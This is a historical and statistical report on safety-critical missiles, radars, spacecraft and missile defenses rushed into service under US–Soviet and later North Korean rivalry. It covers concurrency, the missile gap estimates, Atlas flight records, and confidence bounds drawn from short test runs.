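# Safety-critical systems fielded early under rivalry: what went wrong and which tests survived

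## What counts as early fielding and how its results are measured

Fielding a military or space system means putting it into real service rather than testing it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both rushed missiles, warning radars, satellites and spacecraft towards service because their leaders feared falling behind. The United States rushed again in 2004, with interceptors meant to stop North Korean missiles. Some of these systems killed people or raised false alarms. Others worked, at least one of them very well. To judge the effect of rushing, we first need to know what an unhurried program looks like.

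### The normal path to service

GAO's *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* (1994), a review by US congressional auditors, describes the American procedure as a series of approvals that the Department of Defense calls milestones. Officials first decide whether a military need justifies studying possible weapons. They then approve a program, set its goals for cost, schedule and performance, and have the builders demonstrate the concept. The next approval starts full engineering development, in which designers finish the design, prove the factory process and test the system. This approval often also commits the department to low-rate initial production, a small first batch. The approval after that allows full-rate production and deployment.

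Builders run developmental tests to see whether the design works. Users or independent testers run operational tests of the production system under realistic conditions. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) points out that an operational test also covers the crew, their training and their tactics, so a weapon can fail even if every part works. Acceptance follows when the users formally decide that the system is fit for them to take over from the builder. Commanders also declare a date for initial operational capability, after which they may rely on a first, limited version of the system.

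The Soviet path had similar steps under other names. Designers ran their own tests, a state commission supervised further tests, the government accepted the system, and the armed forces put it on combat duty. This is the Soviet and Russian term for a system formally on watch or ready for use. Spacecraft builders make too few units for a production decision to matter much. Their nearest equivalent to an operational test is a complete uncrewed flight.

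Most of the historical cases predate the American rules on operational testing. Congress first required reports on operational test results in 1971, according to the National Research Council, and created an independent director of operational testing only in 1983. The people who rushed missiles into service around 1960 therefore departed from engineering practice but did not break these laws, which this report uses as a standard for assessing what they did.

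Even modern U.S. law allows a weapon to be used before testing under realistic conditions is finished. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, as amended to 2021, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete, and a study based only on computer models or simulation does not count as that test. Congress extended the rule to elements of the missile defense system in 2017. But the rule limits how many units the Defense Department makes, not whether it uses them. If a system goes into operational use before the production decision, a 2006 clause requires the test director to report to Congress "as soon as practicable".

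### Where the time comes from

Managers in a hurry can save time at almost any point on this path. They can overlap development, testing, production and deployment, a practice called concurrency. They can also leave out components and add them later, accept known faults, or postpone tests until the system is in service.

Concurrency is the most common of these, and it can occur without a foreign rival. In 1994 GAO found that programs rarely did early operational testing before production. The Air Force bought all 65 units of one radar jammer, for $256 million, before any operational test. It put most of them in storage, installed 24 on aircraft, and switched those off a year later because they performed poorly. The Navy began producing a training aircraft, the T-45A, and learned a year later that it was unsuitable for carriers. The redesign included a new engine and new wings. Concurrency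 usually leads to retrofits, which are changes to units already delivered to fix faults found later. The small first batch also tends to grow. The original plan for one air-to-air missile was 810 units over two years of low-rate production, but the total passed 4,100 over six years.

These examples were chosen from well over a hundred audits, so they illustrate the mechanism but are little help in estimating how often it occurs. The Department of Defense disputed the size of the problem. It also argued that requiring tests before production would lengthen schedules and stop production lines, which also costs money. GAO accepted part of this argument for ships, satellites and other complex items built slowly in small numbers, and suggested testing their key subsystems first.

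When a program cuts ground tests, faults stay in the machine and turn up later, in flight. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) describes three levels of proof: the components work individually, they work together in a controlled setting, and they work together in a realistic one. To meet an early fielding date, managers of the US Army's THAAD, a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, overruled their testers and cut back the first two levels. Components, including the seeker that finds and tracks the target, went to flight tests without ground testing. Eight flights in a row failed. The initial version was supposed to take just under five years and cost $2.5 billion. It took more than eight years and cost $4.2 billion, and along the way the program dropped the requirement to field that version.

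Skipping a step does not always do harm. Boeing tested the main components of its 777-200 airliner together in a laboratory under simulated flight conditions, and the US aviation regulator then certified the first aircraft for overseas flight on the basis of test results. That approval normally requires two years of service. Boeing skipped the service period because it had already learned what those two years would have shown, so an omitted step is best judged by what the builders knew without it.

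### Which programs count

A program belongs to this history if it meets three conditions:

- Documents from the time show that decision-makers feared a particular rival.
- They set or advanced a date because of that fear.
- To meet the date, someone shortened, reordered or dropped a normal step.

The first two conditions are needed because programs are often rushed for domestic reasons. The National Research Council explains that program managers win promotion by getting their program to the next milestone, which gives them a strong reason to keep to the schedule and leave defects to be fixed later. The case of the 65 jammers involved a missing test, but without evidence that fear of an opponent set their delivery date, it counts as ordinary procurement trouble. The third condition excludes programs that moved fast but had a large budget and kept all their tests.

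Records often show clearly that a step was cut. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) reported in February of that year that the Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the Pentagon test director's recommendations for flight testing but would not complete many of the actions before September, when fielding was planned. Motives are harder to establish. A general who warns of a rival's lead may believe it, or may want a larger budget. The second condition helps here because it depends on whether the warning actually moved a date.

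### Measuring the outcome

Deaths are the clearest measure, but the number depends on whether people were near the failure. The same fault can kill a crew in one program and destroy an uncrewed rocket in another. For warning systems, the closest equivalent is the false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening. Such a system can also fail by missing a real attack, but peacetime records cannot show this because there are no attacks to detect.

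Counts of test failures depend partly on judgment. The National Research Council describes a "scoring conference" of six to eight people, including representatives of the program manager, who decide whether an event in a test counts as a failure. Engineers also sometimes change a system, especially its software, during a test. A system may have few recorded failures only because its tests were easy, and a program with many early failures may have better tests. GAO found that the Navy's SLAM-ER missile went through more than 6,000 tests, but unrealistic conditions in the system-level tests hid limitations that contributed to its failure when the customer tested it realistically.

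The share of delivered units that work is a stricter measure, because people rely on that equipment. At best, 24 of the 65 jammers worked, and later none did. Another measure is the cost of retrofits. The Navy bought over 700 radar warning receivers for $467 million and later spent $96 million, about a fifth of the purchase price, on correcting and upgrading them, although some of that money paid for improvements rather than repairs.

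The last measure is the number of months between declared and real capability. It bears most directly on early fielding, since the purpose was to have something working by a certain date, but it also requires the most judgement. Officials announce the date of declared capability, while the date of real capability has to be worked out from tests, repair records or later admissions. Sometimes the builders' own labels indicate the gap. Defense Daily, reporting an analysis of the American interceptors, twenty-four of which were already in place, noted that the Missile Defense Agency defined their "Early" rating as "emergency, low confidence capability".

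### What a run of successes proves

Rushed programs have few test results, and their defenders often point out that the last several tests went well. The strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Suppose a missile has the same unknown probability R of success on every flight, and no flight affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then R^n. A low R makes a long run unlikely. The 95 percent lower bound on reliability is the value of R at which the run would still occur one time in twenty:

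R^n = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/n)

For five flights the result is about 55 percent. A missile that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass five straight flights in one attempt out of twenty, so five flights are too few to rule out such a missile. The 55 percent is not an estimate of the missile's reliability, since the observed success rate is 100 percent.

| Successes in a row, no failures | 95 percent lower bound on reliability |
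|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a handbook for US Army statisticians, gives the same method with an allowance for failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 90 percent reliability from 29 to 46. Engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone used similar methods in the 1920s, according to *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), written at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory during the Moon race.

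Benedict also addressed the objection that the formula might not apply to a one-off aerospace device, which lacks the long production history of the parts whose shipments the telephone engineers checked. He assumed that, before any test, every reliability between zero and one was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one more success to the run. Five successes then give a bound of still only about 61 percent, instead of 55, and the average reliability of the batches that would pass such a test is six in seven.

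The assumptions usually make the system look more reliable than it is. Tests are often less demanding than war, and designers change the hardware between flights, so the trials are not of the same object. Because of common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent units at once, ten successes in similar conditions are much weaker evidence than ten independent successes. It is also tempting to start counting after the last failure. THAAD had eight failures before two successes. If the corrected missile counts as a new design, two successes support a lower bound of 22 percent; if all ten flights count as trials of one design, the bound falls below 4 percent. Which bound is fairer depends on how much the engineers really changed, which the formula cannot determine.

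Demanding statistical proof from every program would be unreasonable. The National Research Council gives the example of buying 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of the target at least 80 percent of the time. Measuring that rate to within five percentage points, with 90 percent confidence, would use up about 148 missiles. No defense ministry will fire 15 percent of its stock to check the rest. The panel concluded that for complex systems, standard statistics alone often cannot support the certificate of effectiveness that American law requires.

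Counting successes also leaves out much of what engineers learn from tests. Measuring how close a part came to its limit tells them more than a pass or a fail, and Benedict thought about six samples might suffice for such a test if one was prepared to assume how the measurements vary. Tests are also used to find faults, and one trial may be enough for that, as when a single ground run exposes a bad valve. Early fielding under pressure threatens both measurement and fault-finding, and the loss of fault-finding usually does damage sooner.

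### The cases

Famous disasters are over-represented in any list of this kind because an explosion leads to an inquiry, then memoirs, then histories, while a rushed radar that worked leaves little record beyond its commissioning date. The table therefore can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The table includes rockets and spacecraft that had not yet entered service, and for these the year is that of the first launch attempt, crewed flight or accident.

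| System | Rival feared | Date | Step cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan I missiles (US) | Soviet Union | 1959–62 | Finishing development before production and deployment |
| Greenland warning radar (US) | Soviet Union | 1960 | Completing the installation before going on watch |
| R-16 missile (USSR) | United States | 1960 | Draining the fuelled rocket before repairs |
| Apollo 1 spacecraft (US) | Soviet Union | 1967 | Finishing engineering changes before delivery |
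| Soyuz 1 spacecraft (USSR) | United States | 1967 | A fully successful flight without a crew |
| Saturn V Moon rocket (US) | Soviet Union | 1967 | Flight-testing the stages one by one |
| N1 Moon rocket (USSR) | United States | 1969 | Running the complete first stage on the ground |
| Oko warning satellites (USSR) | United States | 1982 | Correcting known faults before acceptance |
| Midcourse missile defense (US) | North Korea | 2004 | Operational tests before deployment |

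## How fear of a rival turns into a deadline

Rushed programs tend to start in a similar way. Intelligence analysts estimate when a rival will have a weapon, a public shock makes the danger feel close, political leaders name a date, and engineers work backwards from that date to set a schedule. The order can vary; with the Greenland warning radar, the shock came before the most alarming estimates.

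In June 1955, US Air Force planners asked for three northern radars. They expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by perhaps the early 1960s, and they wanted at least 15 minutes' warning so that American bombers could take off before the warheads landed. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own history of the radars, reports that the service shelved the plan because of its likely cost of $1.3 billion. Then, on October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that it had a rocket able to reach America. The Air Force revived the plan on November 7.

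Planners now worked from a forecast that the Soviet Union could launch 100 ICBMs by 1960. They scheduled radars at Thule in Greenland for 1959, in Alaska for early 1960, and in Britain for 1961. The new plan was also cheaper, at an estimated $750 million, so fear may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, the Air Force had shelved the idea for more than two years, and Congress funded the Thule site within three months of the idea's revival.

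### The missile gap

Americans came to call the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". US intelligence agencies had at first expected Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a CIA briefing note, records that they moved this forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a CIA estimate that the agencies approved in December 1957, gives their reasoning. They expected the Soviets to have ten prototype missiles in trained hands by the new date, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Their evidence of flight tests was four launches from the new Soviet range, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence dissented. He thought the other two launches had been rehearsals for the satellites and that tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

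The figures of 100 and 500 missiles measured Soviet capacity. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an August 1958 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, explains in a footnote that the numbers were selected "arbitrarily" to show what Soviet industry could produce and deploy. The estimators had no direct evidence that it was preparing to do either. By then they had moved the first ten missiles to 1959, the 100 to 1960 and the 500 to 1961 or 1962. Such a footnote is of little use to a planner who needs a completion date for a radar, which may be why a figure for what a rival could build became the figure to plan against.

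The forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs seems to have come from an earlier scare about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap. Air Force analysts believed that the Soviet Union wanted to attack a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 long-range bombers, and forecast roughly that many. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of bombers photographed near the Moscow factory. The last digits ran only from 0 to 4, so the factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed at about the time of Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

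Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes Sputnik as a psychological shock to the American public. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programs that the government started or accelerated in response. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev added to the alarm in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. That year the US defense secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead in missiles. His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because intelligence agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The new method was better, but it produced a lower estimate in an election year, and the senators who questioned the head of the CIA about it were openly suspicious.

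They had less reason for suspicion than they thought. A panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to have flown 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959. The count was 25, and the panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960, Office of the Historian edition) therefore ruled out a crash program. The Air Force agreed, but argued in a dissent that the Soviet Union was seeking decisive military superiority rather than deterrence. The agencies still expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed most of the places where launchers might be, so the estimators reasoned that missiles could have been deployed without being seen. In August 1960, the agencies still could not identify any operational launch site away from the test range (*Soviet Capabilities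 for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Office of the Historian edition). Their preferred totals for mid-1963 nonetheless ranged from 200 to 700 launchers.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. The first fully successful American spy satellite flew that August and brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, many suspected missile sites turned out not to be missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the CIA and the British, also told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian edition) cut the agencies' estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

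Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared the February 1960 forecasts with the actual numbers. Their study is also in Bird and Bird's edited collection.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961 the agreed forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, and even the corrected range of September 1961 was probably too high. RussianSpaceWeb counts only six launch pads for the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM. The R-7 was a poor weapon, with a normal reaction time of about ten hours according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American estimators concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller type. The Soviet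 leaders did rush the smaller missiles, including the R-16.

### North Korea and the year 2004

In 1995 American intelligence agencies judged that a new long-range missile threat was at least 15 years away. Congress set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to review that judgment. It did not ask the commission to recommend a response. In July 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission reported unanimously that the danger from North Korea, Iran and Iraq was growing. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* quotes its main warning that these states could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, or ten years for Iraq. The commission added that the United States might get little or no warning before a missile entered service.

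Six weeks later, on August 31, 1998, North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan in an attempt to put a small satellite into orbit. The attempt failed, but the rocket had a third stage that American analysts had not expected.

"Five years from a decision" gives a date only if the date of the decision is known, and the commissioners doubted that outsiders would know it. Anyone who wanted a deadline had to assume that the five years had already begun. Five years from the report was 2003.

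On December 17, 2002, President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to begin fielding a ground-based missile defense, with initial operational capabilities in 2004. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004), a critique of the plan, describes the dispute that followed over what had determined the date. The Defense Department called the date "event driven", meaning that it depended on progress in development and testing, while critics called it "schedule driven".

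The critics have the stronger case. The president had named 2004 as the year about 21 months before the target date of September 30. GAO warned that much of the recommended work on testing would not be finished by then, but the date did not change. Instead, the Missile Defense Agency reduced what it would deliver. It had planned ten interceptors for the end of September, and by July it was promising only "several". Planners at Thule had also kept to an early target date with fewer radars than they wanted, although there the cause was a spending limit, and the date slipped as well.

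### How early the deadlines were

The Thule radar reached initial operational capability on October 1, 1960. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963 and was adding about one a week, so it probably passed 100 launchers in the second half of that year. The forecast was for 100 missiles rather than launchers, and the estimators assumed roughly four missiles for every three launchers, which would put the hundredth missile a few months earlier. By either count, the radar was ready about three years before the force it was meant to detect. If it had met its original target of 1959, it would have been about four years early.

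Thule's date, however, was late for the first few missiles. RussianSpaceWeb dates the first operational R-7 pad at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, to December 1959, ten months earlier.

North Korea first tested an ICBM on July 4, 2017, nearly 13 years after the American target date. The gap is about eight years if measured to North Korea's satellite launch of December 2012, which demonstrated much of the same rocketry. It would be longer if measured to a reliable weapon, which requires more than a single test flight.

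| System | Fielding date | Feared threat | When it appeared | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar | October 1960 | 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 | 1963 | About 3 |
| Midcourse missile defense | September 2004 (target) | North Korean ICBM within five years of a decision | July 2017 (first test) | About 13 |

Whether the Rumsfeld Commission was wrong is harder to say. The Arms Control Association called it "spectacularly wrong" because, in the years after the report, none of the states it named had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* reached the opposite conclusion after a leaked assessment that North Korea could fit a nuclear warhead to a long-range missile. Both readings are possible because the commission's five-year forecast ran from the date a country decided to build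 such a missile. If North Korea made its real decision around 2012, five years was about right. The 2004 deadline assumed that the decision had come early.

### Who gained from the numbers

The military services had money at stake in the missile gap. A large Soviet missile force justified more American bombers and missiles, which meant a bigger budget for the Air Force and less for the Army and Navy. In line with these interests, the Air Force usually forecast the most Soviet missiles and the Army and Navy the fewest. Kaplan describes officers of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, giving briefings about Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

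Contractors took part too. In the summer of 1958, Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, heard from the CIA that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. He knew from his own company that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so either the CIA was missing tests or the forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles was wrong. Lanphier believed the CIA was missing tests, as did Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, who took the complaint to President Eisenhower. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none.

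Self-interest explains less of the error than one might expect. The Air Force figure for mid-1961, 185 launchers, was within the range that all the agencies accepted, including the CIA, which had no missile program of its own to promote. The Army and Navy had as much reason to estimate low as the Air Force had to estimate high, and they happened to be closer to the truth. Self-interest probably better explains why the Air Force resisted the correction once there were photographs.

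The clearest evidence on North Korea concerns advocates of missile defense. Nine days after the Rumsfeld report came out, Spring's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* (1998), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, used it to argue that the threat might be immediate. By the following January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999), the dispute over warning time could decide whether a multibillion-dollar homeland defense was pursued aggressively. This shows that the estimate was useful to people who wanted the system anyway, but not that they disbelieved it.

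### The case for setting such dates

The planners' best defense is that the radar had a long lead time. Even on an urgent schedule, Thule took 35 months to go from the new requirement to initial operational capability. If the Air Force had waited for the corrected estimate of September 1961 before ordering the radar, then at the same pace it would have become operational in August 1964, after the Soviet Union had passed 100 launchers.

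A late radar was also a greater risk than an early one, because it might have left the bombers to be destroyed on their runways, while a radar that came three years early only wasted some money. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that the estimators thought 1961 would be the Soviet Union's best opportunity, because the United States had not yet built many missile sites that could survive an attack. A safer, later deadline would have missed the period they were worried about.

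Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on Soviet production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the weapon was so dangerous and, according to the CIA's later account, because American defense planners were pressing for figures.

So the planners could have known how weak the evidence for their estimate was, even though they could not have known the right number. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find deployed missiles was significant evidence, and that rejecting it led to overestimates. Eisenhower had an aide work out what had gone wrong with the bomber forecast, and as a result he resisted much of the pressure over missiles.

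Lead time also justifies starting early more than it justifies declaring a system ready on a fixed day. A government can start building at once and let the fielding date depend on the tests it sees the rival conduct. Kent was confident that the United States had detected virtually all successful Soviet ICBM launches, so this approach was practical, at least against the Soviet Union. The Rumsfeld Commission thought newer missile powers might give no such warning.

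Even with notice, there could be little time to spare. The first successful Soviet ICBM test, in August 1957, came 28 months before the first pad at Plesetsk entered service, and the radar at Thule took 35 months to build. A radar ordered on the day of that test would have been ready about seven months after the first missiles at Plesetsk, though still about three years before the hundredth.

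## Deploying missiles while still designing them: Atlas and Titan

The American missile program was already in a hurry when the missile gap scare began. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that it could have its first long-range missiles in five to six years, given good management, money, priority and looser performance requirements. By March 23, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), the Air Force had agreed to relax the requirements and speed up the work as much as possible. General Bernard Schriever took charge of the program and saved time mainly through concurrency. The program produced Atlas, the first American ICBM, and Titan I, an alternative in case Atlas failed.

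### Ordering everything at once

By October 1954 the program had a calendar of "decision dates". Air & Space Forces Magazine says planners entered every component on it, along with the ground installations for testing and the training of crews, so that each would be ready when it was required for the next step. Schriever's people started from a forecast of the design, whereas the factory, base builders and instructors in an ordinary program start from a finished one.

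The Air Force also chose bases early. In December 1955 it received orders to have 120 missiles on three bases by January 1960. It picked its second base, Warren in Wyoming, two weeks before the first Atlas flew in June 1957. That Atlas lost thrust, and a safety officer blew it up. On December 12, 1957, the government ordered nine Atlas squadrons, five days before the first successful Atlas flight.

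| Missile | Deployment first ordered or approved | First successful flight | First unit handed to its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | December 1955 | December 1957 | September 1959 |
| Titan I | November 1956 | February 1959 | May 1962 |
| Thor | November 1957 | September 1957 | June 1959 |

Thor was a shorter-range missile that the United States stationed in Britain. The order to deploy it came only two months after a successful flight, and its flight tests ended in December 1959, the same month the British took over their third squadron.

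Concurrency rose and fell with fear of the Soviet Union. In August 1957 the National Security Council approved cutting Thor production to what the tests required, lowering Titan's priority, and reducing contractors' overtime. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4. By the end of November the Air Force had orders to deploy Thor, by mid-December it had orders to expand Atlas, and in April 1958 Titan regained equal priority.

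Schriever did limit the program's dependence on any one contractor. Atlas and Titan had separate contractors for guidance, propulsion, nose cone and airframe, so that no single company's failure could stop both, as the historian Jack Neufeld explains in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020). This arrangement gave less protection against faults that appear only when the parts of one missile first work together, or when a crew first tries to launch it.

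Under a 1953 plan, Atlas would have become operational in 1965, but the first missiles went on alert in 1959. Concurrency explains only part of the time saved. The requirements were also looser, money was nearly unlimited, and lighter hydrogen bombs had let the designers reduce Atlas from five engines to three.

### What a late fault costs

Concurrency saves the months that a program would otherwise spend waiting for test results. The price depends on how many units leave the factory before a fault turns up:

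retrofit cost = units delivered before the fault is found × cost of changing each

Suppose a factory delivers four missiles a month and a flight test exposes a bad valve after ten months. Forty missiles have the valve. If replacing it in the field costs $150,000, the bill is $6 million. Had a ground test found the fault in the second month, the bill would have been $1.2 million. A program that waited for the test before building anything would have paid nothing for retrofits, but its first missile would have come ten months later. (These figures are invented.)

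Spending $6 million to save ten months is a bargain for a country that expects an attack, but the formula leaves out the time repairs take. If one team of mechanics needs two weeks per missile, it will take 80 weeks from the discovery of a fault to repair all forty. Until then, some of the missiles on duty will have a valve known to be faulty. Ten such faults, found one after another, could use up all the time saved. Concurrency therefore works best when the design is already nearly right, tests find faults quickly, and the faulty part is easy to reach.

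Missile bases fail the last condition because their concrete structures are much harder to change than a valve in a missile. Most of the Atlas money went into bases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009) puts the project's cost at $8 billion by 1959, with only about a quarter spent on designing and developing the missile.

### The Atlas flight record

Convair, the maker of Atlas, tested it in four series. Series A flew with only the booster engines, and later series added parts and range, ending with Series D, the first version meant for service. Cleary's *The 6555th*, the official history of the Air Force unit that launched missiles at Cape Canaveral, describes each flight, so the flights can be counted.

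| Series | Flights from Cape Canaveral, 1957–59 | Successful | Partly successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | At least 3 | Outcome of 3 not given | At least 2 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The success rate hardly improved from Series B to Series D. Each series was harder than the one before, so a flat rate may still mean progress, but the version going into service was about as unreliable as its predecessors.

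The worst period came just before the missile was due. In the first half of 1959, six of eight test missiles failed to meet most of their objectives, and the first three Series D missiles all exploded within three minutes of launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that after a fifth Atlas in a row exploded, the defense secretary called Schriever and the contractors to a meeting about "our" problem. The failures delayed the operational date by 60 days. By then the first launch complex at Vandenberg in California was finished, and builders were working on others in California, Wyoming and Nebraska.

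Series D flew successfully on July 28 and again on August 11, and the Air Force accepted Atlas on September 1, 1959. By then the service version had flown five times, with three explosions followed by two successes. As with THAAD, the lower bound on reliability depends on whether the repaired missile counts as a new design. If it does, only the last two flights count and the bound is 22 percent. If all five count, it is about 8 percent. The officers who accepted Atlas therefore had almost no statistical evidence that it was good, although five of the next eight test flights went very well.

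On September 9 a crew from Strategic Air Command, which would operate the missile, launched an Atlas from Vandenberg with the contractor's help. San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down* records that it landed within a mile of its target, more than 5,000 miles away. The head of the command declared the missile operational around the same time. One of the three missiles at the complex went on alert soon afterwards, and all three were on alert with nuclear warheads by October 31.

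Richard Hallion, the Air Force's historian, wrote in his foreword to Johnson's *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002) that in bypassing red tape the program had also removed some necessary checks and balances, which led to a series of failed flight tests and to cost overruns. The book treats the Air Force's response, configuration control, as an invention. Configuration control keeps the design, the drawings and the hardware consistent with one another while engineers keep changing all three. Johnson, who began by studying what made the aerospace industry successful, came to think that nearly any development project needs it.

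Atlas rockets of all kinds flew 576 times up to 2004, and 477 of the flights (83 percent) succeeded. Many of those rockets were satellite launchers that benefited from decades of corrections, so this rate is a poor guide to the reliability of a missile on alert in 1960. Thor's record may be better evidence for concurrency. One count in Air & Space Forces Magazine lists nine failures in 140 launches up to April 1964, although it must leave out many of the early tests.

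### Bases that differed and silos that exploded

In April 1958 the Air Force decided that, from the fifth Atlas squadron onward, bases should withstand a nearby nuclear blast. Construction of the first bases was about to start or had started, and the Air Force did not rebuild them to the new standard. It ended up with several kinds of base:

- The first Series D missiles stood in the open on launch pads like those at Cape Canaveral. Later ones lay flat in shelters with no protection against blast.
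- Series E missiles lay in concrete "coffins" under earth, which could take about 25 pounds per square inch of blast pressure.
- Series F missiles stood in underground silos built for 100 pounds per square inch.

The squadron at Vandenberg had all three series at once. Leaving old bases as they are saves the cost of retrofitting them, but crews, manuals and spare parts then have to cover several versions of one weapon.

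The bases were so difficult to build that in 1960 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, created a task force for each site to get it working. The missile wing at Warren credits these teams with a drastic improvement, according to Exchange Monitor's *USAF wants to solidify requirements for Sentinel silos, launch centers*, and the Air Force has revived them for Sentinel, its next ICBM. But it has also repeated the original mistake: Brigadier General William Rogers, who runs the ICBM programs, said in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that "based on the need for speed" the service had started designing Sentinel's silos and launch centers before settling the detailed requirements. This did not work as hoped, and the Air Force had to go back and settle them.

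Atlas and Titan I burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Because the oxygen boils away, crews had to load it just before launch, and they practiced by pumping large amounts of it into a missile in a closed concrete shaft. Between June 1963 and May 1964, accidents during these exercises destroyed four of the Air Force's 72 Atlas Series F silos and the missiles inside them. Three of the silos were around Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one was near Altus, Oklahoma. Titan I had similar accidents. In December 1960 an elevator at Vandenberg failed while lowering a fueled missile, and the explosion wrecked the test silo. In May 1962 another explosion destroyed a missile in its silo near Chico, California, before the contractor had handed the site over to the Air Force.

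Haste is only part of the explanation, because liquid oxygen in a confined space is dangerous on any schedule. But the schedule led the Air Force to commit to dozens of silos for this propellant before it had much experience handling liquid oxygen underground.

All thirteen Atlas squadrons were operational by Christmas 1962. The Air Force began retiring them in May 1964, after the solid-fueled Minuteman, which needed no fueling before launch, had made them obsolete. The Series D missiles were supposed to serve until 1967. The Air Force retired Titan I at the same time as Atlas, after about three years of service.

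### Golden Ram

Contractors' engineers worked alongside the crews at the early Atlas launches from Vandenberg. In September 1960, Strategic Air Command crews trained there by Convair were supposed to take over. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum, the first five launches the command directed all failed. An investigation concluded that Atlas was far from ready for the Air Force to operate without supervision.

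The missile itself was probably not the main cause of the five straight failures. In the last months of 1959, five of eight test flights from Cape Canaveral had been very successful. If the Air Force crews had had the same chance of success at each launch, they would have failed five times in a row less than one time in a hundred. Eight flights are a small basis for comparison, and conditions at the two sites differed. Still, the gap suggests that something changed between Convair's launches and the Air Force's. The obvious candidates are the crews, their instructions, and the equipment at the operational sites.

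The Air Force responded with a program called Golden Ram, which ran from November 1960 to August 1961. Its remedies fit that explanation. The San Diego Air & Space Museum describes it as extremely intense training, in which every operational missile unit received simplified documentation for the hardware and new procedures. The stated aim was for every launch to succeed. Schriever required five successful launches in a row before the program could end, the last two by Air Force crews with no help from Convair.

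This operational test was weak in its counting, but its final two launches did test the missile together with the people who would have to fire it in a war. None of Convair's flights from Cape Canaveral had done that.

Suppose a missile and its crew succeed 55 percent of the time. If the Air Force announces in advance that it will make exactly five launches, the chance that all five succeed is 5 percent. If it keeps launching until five in a row succeed, the chance grows with every attempt:

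| Launches allowed | Chance that a 55 percent system produces five successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 36% |
| No limit | 100% |

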